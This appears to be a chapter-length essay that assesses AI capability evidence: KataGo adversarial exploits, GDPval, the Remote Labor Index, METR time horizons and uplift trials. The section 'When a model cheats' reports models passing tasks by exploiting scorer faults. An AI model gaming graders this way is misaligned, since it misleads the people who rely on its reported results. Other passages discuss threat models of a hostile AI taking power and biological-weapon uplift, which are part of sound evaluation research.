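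AI had surpassed the best human players of the board game Go years before Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues published *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They trained a program purely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but lost to human amateurs. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a danger that KataGo did not detect until too late.

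Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, learned to exploit the weakness and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. The weakness has also been hard to remove. Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), and newly trained attackers still beat all three.

KataGo would defeat any professional who played normal Go, so it is superhuman on average. It still loses to an amateur who uses the best strategy anyone has found against it. Go professionals have weaknesses too, but no one has found a simple strategy that lets amateurs beat them nearly every time.

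How much a system's average performance matters depends on whether anyone is trying to exploit its weaknesses. Patients mostly don't try to fool a system that reads medical scans, so its average accuracy is a good guide to its value. People trying to stop a hostile AI would look for its weaknesses, so its average result in an ordinary contest is much weaker evidence that they would fail. However, the researchers who beat KataGo could play it as often as they liked while it stayed the same. People facing a hostile AI might have no such chance to practise, unless its developers had looked for its weaknesses before releasing it.

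## Work samples judged against professionals

Work-sample studies test AI on tasks from real jobs, so they resemble most paid work more closely than games and grid puzzles do. Researchers take a task that a professional has done, such as preparing a price quote or drawing a floor plan, and give an AI system the same brief and files. Judges then compare the two products. Ideally, they work in the same field and don't know which product came from the AI.

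### GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) built a test of this kind, *GDPval*, covering 44 occupations. They started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US economic output, and from each sector they chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. An occupation counted as mostly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its officially listed tasks as digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency.

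Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a customer. The tasks are one-shot, meaning the model gets all the necessary information at the start and cannot ask questions or revise its work after feedback.

For the main results, professionals judged work from 220 of the 1,320 tasks. They saw the brief and the unlabelled products, and rated the AI's product as better than, as good as or worse than the human one. They spent an average of more than an hour on each comparison. Style could sometimes reveal which product was the AI's, because OpenAI's models tended to use em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

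Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result at launch, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. The paper describes this as "just over half the tasks", but the professionals won the other 52.4%. A competitor's model came first on OpenAI's own test, which counts in OpenAI's favour.

The best result had risen to 74% by February 2026, according to *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, an Epoch AI report (Brand and Burnham, 2026). GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%. The "win or tie" measure counts a tie for both sides, so two equally good professionals who tied 14% of the time would each score 57% (43% wins plus 14% ties), not 50%. GPT-5.2 Pro is well above that level, with more than two wins for every loss.

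This is much better evidence for the capability premise than an exam score because it compares AI with experienced professionals on tasks that resemble their work. However, each task has only one product for comparison, and the graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

Some rankings with similar names do not include people at all. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA, which compares models' products only with those of other models and uses an AI judge. It reports Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap d between two ratings gives the chance that the higher-rated side wins:

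P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the second version of this ranking. On the usual Elo scale, judges would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time. The gap would be the same whether both models were far better than professionals or far worse. The table of professional tasks on OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, has no GDPval row, so it provides no newer comparison with people.

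### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a client would accept an AI's finished project. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, built the index from 240 freelance projects. Most came from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, who sold the researchers old work samples, including the brief, the input files and the delivered product. In one project, the freelancer had to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, given only a recorded voiceover.

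Evaluators compare the AI's product with the freelancer's and know which is which. The AI passes if its product satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does and a reasonable client would accept it. Three evaluators judge each product, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The evaluators' 94.4% agreement rate is unimpressive because nearly every product failed. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of products at random would agree about 95% of the time. The actual evaluators also spent an average of only 11 minutes on each product, though that is long enough to spot many of the failures. One AI delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Almost 18% of the AI products had corrupted files, and 36% were incomplete.

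The best agent at launch, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Part of the increase came from a better set-up. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had an hour per project and little relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work before submission. The published rates do not show how much of the gain came from the models. Fable 5 did nearly twice as well as Opus 4.8 with similar tools, which suggests that the model matters a lot, but Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50.

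The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which an evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, much as models kept their order in the ImageNet retest even though their scores fell.

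### Why the results are so far apart

In February 2026, the best AI results were 74% on GDPval and about 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare AI with professionals, so quoting only one result can make AI look either better than most experts or nearly useless.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them, based on their work | Mostly past freelance projects |
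| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical products | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, designs, video, audio |
| Pass mark | Judges prefer the AI's product or call a tie | The product meets the brief as well as the freelancer's, and a client would accept it |
| GPT-5 at launch | 39.0% | 1.7% |

Task length is probably only a minor explanation. GDPval win rates fell as tasks got longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the Remote Labor Index stayed flat or rose slightly with the time the freelancer had needed. APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal work, also suggests that length matters little. Its tasks take people only about two hours, but the best model scored 30% in February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham. The test's creators had revised the tasks to make them hard for models.

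The pass mark doesn't explain the gap either. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate the GPT-5 products that had lost. The experts rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, most of the others as usable but weaker than the human version, and some as better. If GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, only about 18% of its products were unfit for use. Counting every usable product as a pass would therefore raise GPT-5's GDPval score to about 82% and widen the gap.

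The Remote Labor Index and GDPval also differ in their tasks and the kinds of file they require. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that evaluators can inspect in a web viewer. This rules out back-end programming, for example, and favours multimedia work, at which AI is relatively weak. The agents' early successes included report writing and code for interactive charts, which are much closer to the work in GDPval. The index also requires a whole project, so one corrupted file can make an otherwise good submission fail.

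*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found that AI had improved broadly and continuously, with little sign of sudden jumps confined to narrow groups of tasks. But it included only tasks that language models could address, so the finding may not extend to video editing or 3D design. Claims that AI matches professionals at "digital work" therefore need to specify the kind of work.

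### Accountants on simplified tasks

In October 2026, the company Mercor published a study in which AI beat every person tested. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes how 12 licensed accountants, with an average of about five and a half years' experience, completed four month-end closing tasks. They had to search a company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations and deliver a table. They averaged about 37%, and the best score on any task was about 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes each time, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours.

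Twelve people are enough to show a difference this large on these four tasks, but not to describe accountants in general, and four tasks cover very little of accounting. Even if the AI's 20 attempts were independent, a system with a 14% failure rate would succeed on all 20 attempts in about 5% of such sets. Repeated attempts at the same four tasks provide even less information about how often the model would fail on new ones.

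Mercor had simplified the tasks from a harder benchmark designed to make models fail. The original tasks contained realistic but easily missed requirements that built on one another, so overlooking one number could ruin the score. The people who wrote the tasks expected junior accountants to average only 30%. The accountants had no colleagues to ask and did not already know the company. These conditions probably favoured the AI, which can read every file without getting tired.

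Mercor recruits professionals to produce data and benchmarks for AI, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge such tests. Barton nevertheless says the results do not show that AI can replace accountants, because the tasks tested what models do best and left out work such as client communication. The results suggest that Claude Opus 5 is faster and more accurate than junior accountants at finding and combining figures when the instructions are complete.

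AI does much worse on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a tax benchmark with incomplete instructions. The best model passed 10.8% of attempts, where a pass means meeting at least 95% of the task's criteria. This threshold is strict, since an agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria would pass only 39% of the time. Surge AI, another company that sells data to AI developers, reports no human score, so the result doesn't show whether tax professionals would do better.

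### Research without a brief

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI on work whose end product nobody had specified. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI research papers, which were unpublished so the agents could not look up the findings. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

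The researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, but the engineering was good. The agents fixed faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although both exceeded the page limit. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The agents' judgement was poor. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both rejected their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious flaws, many of which the human graders also raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to redesign the study.

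Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders had spent months on their own answers and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the study, had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's effects will be slow, so they have a stake in the result, just as Mercor has a stake in its own results. Their team released the reviews, and in a rerun of one question, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

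A bigger gap in the evidence is that no human researcher attempted the same questions in six days. The agents in the study fell well short of a conference standard, but a capable person with a week might have too. The study also doesn't cover newer models such as Claude Opus 5, which Kirgis and colleagues plan to test.

### From tasks to occupations

In nearly all these studies, someone else has already decided what needs doing. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this matters by cutting GDPval briefs to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter briefs. This limits how far the GDPval results can support the argument that AI threatens human survival, because an AI trying to take power would get no brief and would have to find its own tasks and notice when a plan was failing.

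Sometimes the client doesn't know what to ask. In one case from Surge AI, a client named Anna asks whether selling her flat in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. Either date preserves a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But she moved out in August 2024, and if the sale is delayed past August 2027, she could lose the break. GPT-6 Astra didn't mention this deadline in any of its five attempts, while Claude Opus mentioned it every time. An answer that leaves out the deadline is correct, but a good adviser would have warned her about it.

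Work samples also leave out most dealings with clients. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require interaction with the client, and GDPval excludes tasks that depend on communication between people. Freelancers normally ask what the client wants, show a draft and make changes. Including these steps could help the AI, because a client's feedback might let it correct work that was almost acceptable. It could also hurt the AI, because the client might explain the job badly.

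A win rate counts a slight improvement the same as an avoided disaster. Suppose an AI prepares 100 tax returns. It does better than an accountant on 99 of them, saving each client $50, but makes a mistake on the last that costs $10,000. The AI wins 99% of the comparisons, but the clients are $5,050 worse off overall. Experts classed about 3% of GPT-5's GDPval losses as catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. A test with 220 tasks can detect errors that common, but it will usually miss one that occurs once in 10,000 jobs.

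Somebody also has to answer for the work. A professional who signs off an AI's product has to check it, and checking takes time. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the expected time per task, when a person tries the model once and redoes any unsatisfactory work, as

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's time, R is the time to review its product, w is the chance that the product is good enough, and H is the time the professional would need without AI. GPT-5 alone was 90 times faster than professionals. But review took 109 minutes on average, compared with 404 minutes to do the task from scratch, and w was 39%. With review and repairs included, the professional finishes only about 1.12 times faster.

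In one GDPval task, a supervisor at a private investigation firm turns two field reports and some images into a report on an insurance claim. Suppose the supervisor spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing such reports, an AI's version is good enough 74% of the time, and the model and the reviewer need the same share of the time as in the GPT-5 estimate. The reports would then take about six and a half hours a week, freeing about five and a half.

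The AI in this example matches or beats the supervisor on about three-quarters of the reports, but the supervisor still has to assign the investigators, notice when a field report looks doubtful, deal with the insurer and defend disputed findings. AI could still change the occupation a great deal. Brand and Burnham expect that when AI scores highly on these tests, people will spend less time doing tasks and more time delegating and checking them. If each supervisor can then handle more cases, the firm may need fewer supervisors, even though no AI can replace one.

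## Task length measured in human working time

On the Remote Labor Index, AI agents failed short projects about as often as long ones. On software tasks, however, AI succeeds less often the longer the task takes people. METR used this pattern to express an AI system's capability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Amodei's claim that AI can do tasks that take people several hours came from this measure, and many forecasts of superhuman AI also draw on it.

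### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, with the goal of making it 30 times faster.

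The researchers timed skilled people on the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. They then ran each AI model about eight times on each task and scored every attempt automatically as a success or a failure. Where a task had a graded score, the pass mark was a level that represented human performance. Finally, they fitted a curve for each model:

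p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance that the model completes the task, t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which p is 50%), and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve resembles those of item response theory, except that task difficulty comes from human time instead of test-takers' answers. Human time explained about 80% of the variation in models' average success.

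According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. A collection of short tasks doesn't count as one long task. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one.

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore turn some failures into successes, but it would still fail on a large group of tasks.

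### A worked example with Claude Opus 4.5

METR (2026) reports a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite. Those two points determine the whole curve. The figures below are calculated from the formula, not measured by METR.

The log-odds of success are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They fall from 1.39 at 27 minutes, where the chance of success is 80%, to zero at 289 minutes, where it is 50%. That increase in task length is 3.4 doublings, so the log-odds fall by about 0.4 with each doubling. An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than 289 minutes, which puts the log-odds at −0.3 and the chance of success at about 43%. For a 40-hour task, the same curve gives 22%. Because the curve falls so gently, a model with a horizon of nearly five hours can fail many half-hour tasks and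 complete some week-long ones.

A 99% success rate corresponds to log-odds of 4.6. Raising the log-odds that far takes more than 11 halvings of task length, which puts the 99% horizon at about seven seconds. This estimate is too unreliable to take literally, because it depends on the curve having exactly the right shape far from the middle, and the data constrain the curve best near the middle.

The tasks also could not be used to establish 99% reliability. The original suite had 66 tasks of 30 seconds or less. If each counted as an independent test, a model with a true failure rate of 4.4% would still pass all 66 one time in 20. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 independent successes in a row. A single faulty task among the 66 would also cap a perfect model's score at 98.5%. METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon, saying that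 it would need many more very short tasks and that broken ones would distort the result.

### The people METR timed

Kwa and colleagues hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' experience. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally got the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asked them to work as fast as they could. The study used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For 21 of the 169 tasks counted here, the researchers had no measured human times, so they used estimates.

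On the longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts (51%). The recorded task lengths exclude the failed attempts, partly because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But suppose two people finish a task in two and eight hours, and a third gives up after ten. The task is recorded as four hours long, the geometric mean of the two successful times, although the third attempt suggests that it is longer. Excluding failures like this one makes tasks, and therefore AI time horizons, look shorter than they are.

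This failure rate is also relevant to Amodei's claim, which omits how often people succeed. The people in the study often failed, so an AI that succeeds 50% of the time might be well below them on a given task, or level with them.

Human timing data are scarcest for the long tasks needed to test the strongest AI models. When METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31, and the rest are estimates. The 20 hours of human work assigned to the UK AI Security Institute's cyber range, a simulated attack in 32 steps, are also an estimate. Completion rates on the range therefore show how far each model gets, but not how people would perform.

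### The trend since 2019

Horizons have grown from seconds to most of a working day or more.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | not given |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
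| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | above the reliable range |

The GPT-2 value comes from the original study, and the next four come from the enlarged suite. The results became more sensitive to choices of analysis as models solved more of the tasks (METR, 2026). In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake, lowering its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The 320-minute value for Opus 4.5 predates that correction.

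Doubling times depend heavily on where the line starts.

| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite | Growth in a year at the newer rate (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR did not rerun the models from before 2023 on the enlarged suite, so the 196-day figure in that suite's column is partly based on older results. The new tasks also changed the trend, even though the models themselves had not changed. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, and that of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%.

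Some of the apparent acceleration may come from the measuring scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a time horizon of about five minutes, so the trend since 2024 starts in the range where difficulty hardly rose.

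A fairer test of recent speed uses only models beyond it. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes in April 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours ten months later, a doubling about every 115 days. But the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that the doubling time could be anywhere from two to seven months, even with o3's value held fixed. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

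Measurements of the newest models are noisy because these models pass nearly every task, and METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it passes to place it on the curve. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. Above that length, a higher number may reflect only chance results on a few tasks.

Having few tasks at shorter lengths can also distort the fitted curve. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at nearly 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, yet its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes. It failed every task between two and four hours long, but that range had only six samples, most of them from cybersecurity contests.

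### When a model cheats

Because the scoring is automatic, a model can sometimes pass a task without doing it, for instance by exploiting a fault in the scorer. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such cheating in the runs. Human reviewers then decide how to score the suspicious runs, and their decisions can greatly affect the model's measured performance.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks. Four succeed without cheating, three fail, and three pass by cheating. The success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 57% if the reviewers discard those attempts, and 40% if they count them as failures. If success falls with task length as steeply as it does for Opus 4.5, the corresponding 50% horizons are about 34, 13 and 4 hours.

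No single way of scoring runs in which a model cheats gives the correct time horizon. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting them as failures can hide ability, because a model may cheat on a task it could have solved honestly. Discarding them assumes the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. As cheating becomes more common among the best models, a time horizon published without its scoring rule becomes nearly impossible to interpret.

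### Clean tasks and real work

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace knowledge workers or threaten humanity. His complaint about the tasks draws on METR's own account, in which every task is scored automatically, none requires dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes.

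Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by rating tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. This is stronger evidence for the slope of the trend than for its level. However, the suite covers only a modest range of messiness, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when a person judges their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

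The bias in the human sample matters less for the trend than Witkin suggests. If everyone in the sample were twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be double its correct length, but the doubling time would be unchanged. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with task length. That may well happen for the longest tasks, where most of the human times are estimates.

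Familiarity with the work has a larger effect. On a small set of problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI performance was consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. At those ratios, a 16-hour horizon would shrink to between about 50 minutes and three hours if measured by the working time of someone who knows the project.

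Records from inside AI companies fit this picture fairly well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate on its own research tasks rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four human hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight. Applying METR's formula to these figures, with the middle of each range as the task length, gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are fragile because each month's curve is fitted to two points and extended far below two hours.

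In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates a similar 80% horizon for OpenAI, which is 16 minutes when adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and one of about nine minutes for Google. He finds that the horizons predicted for current models by a general index of AI capability are 33 and 41 times too long, respectively. Unfamiliarity with the code could explain a gap of up to about 18 times, so something else must account for the rest, and messier work is the obvious candidate. Naam is right that an 80% horizon from the benchmark greatly overstates what agents do reliably in a real laboratory, but his claim that improvement there is much slower is better supported at 80% success than at 50%.

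Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, also objects to the 50% standard, which he considers a low bar for software that people are meant to rely on. METR replies that horizons at 80% success have grown at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days in the original study compared with 207 at 50%. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter, so at that pace they lagged by 13 to 18 months, which is short enough for an employer to wait. The reply is much weaker for tasks where one failure in a hundred would be too many, because nobody has measured the trend at that level of reliability.

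Marcus adds that the graph concerns software and is weak evidence about general intelligence. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though the data for many of them were less robust. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model therefore has no single time horizon, and a 16-hour horizon in software does not justify claiming a 16-hour horizon in law or biology.

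METR's latest update partly addresses these critics' objections. METR published it on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially while judgement lags behind coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The scoring result is the better comparison because people did the same task.

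### What forecasts can take from the trend

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend line and estimated that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that the study showed little about when AI could replace most workers, except that it was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. That argument was reasonable when horizons seemed to double every seven months, but it is weaker now. Starting from 16 hours in spring 2026, the horizon would reach one working month in early 2027 if it doubled every 89 days, or in early 2028 if it doubled every 196 days.

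Forecasts based on the slower trend have already proved too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be under 15 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. Extrapolating from a year of fast growth can also mislead. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post that put growth at about tenfold a year, predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Past growth came from inputs that cannot all keep growing at the same speed, so the trend will not necessarily continue.

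The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. In the group's fast scenario, as Naam describes it, AI would by now be completing METR-style tasks of several months. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best models are at 30 to 40 hours. Two working months are 334 hours, eight to 11 times as long, so the scenario would be about a year ahead of events if horizons double every four months. That is a modest error for such a bold forecast if the benchmark is the right measure. Compared with the records from inside OpenAI and Google, the scenario's figure is more than 100 times too high.

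Kokotajlo has nevertheless returned to his original date. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him saying that the intelligence explosion seems set for 2027 "after all". The most influential new evidence was a separate METR report from inside Anthropic, from which the company had removed the most important data. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi takes the possibility seriously but puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 below 50%.

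METR's trend is a sound starting point for forecasting an intelligence explosion. It shows that AI is quickly getting better at well-specified software tasks, and METR has detected no plateau. But the forecast also has to assume that these gains carry over to choosing research directions and other work without an automatic score, that reliability rises along with the length of task AI can complete, and that faster coding leads to faster discovery. A task that takes a person a month also tends to involve other people, shifting goals and mistakes that surface weeks later. Extending the trend from 16 hours to 167 can't provide evidence about these factors, because the tasks behind it were designed to exclude them.

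## Randomised trials and records of AI in use

An uplift trial is an experiment that compares people who have AI help with people who do not. Researchers assign the help at random, so any other differences between the two groups are due to chance. Let Y₁ be the average result of people with AI, Y₀ the average result of people without it, and A the result of the AI alone. Then:

uplift = Y₁ − Y₀

AI's lead over people = A − Y₀

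Suppose people get 40% of diagnoses right on their own and a chatbot that reads the full case notes gets 90%, a lead of 50 percentage points. If people leave out important symptoms when they describe the case to the chatbot, they may still get only 40% with its help, an uplift of zero. The reverse can also happen, as with a spell-checker, which cannot write a letter but improves the letters people write.

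The argument about AI seizing power depends mainly on A, because such an AI would be acting for itself. The fear that AI will help an amateur make a biological weapon depends on uplift, as does the modest version of techno-optimism, in which researchers with AI get further than researchers without it.

### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, which cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that experts scored 21.1% on the 107 questions that don't need an image. Their score is probably low because the questions cover more specialised experience than any one virologist has. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that leading models outperform experts on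 benchmarks of this kind.

Hong and colleagues tested whether this knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions and no laboratory training except in safety. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests). The other 76 had the internet without AI.

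In the main result, four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter to AI multiplying it by about 2.6. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal.

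To show that AI has no effect, a trial needs an interval narrow enough to exclude every effect that would matter. This trial's interval was far too wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They added this analysis after the trial because completion rates were low, so it deserves less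 weight than a planned one.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why high test scores did not lead to more completed work. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner has to work out what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer. The models also often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. Some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model.

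The trial began with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and participants got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in August 2025, so it gives little reassurance about the models of late 2026. It was also easier than a real attempt because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. However, the older models and inexperienced users make the AI look less useful than it might now be.

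### The public and medical chatbots

Researchers led by the University of Oxford found a similar gap in medicine. 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* reports that the researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or other sources. Participants read scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out, and had to say what might be wrong and where to seek help.

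People using the chatbots identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods*. But the models did well on standard medical tests without members of the public involved.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that users often did not know which details to give the chatbot, that slight changes in wording produced very different answers, and that users struggled to separate good advice from bad. The writer of an exam question has already picked out the relevant facts, but a patient has to do that alone unless the chatbot asks.

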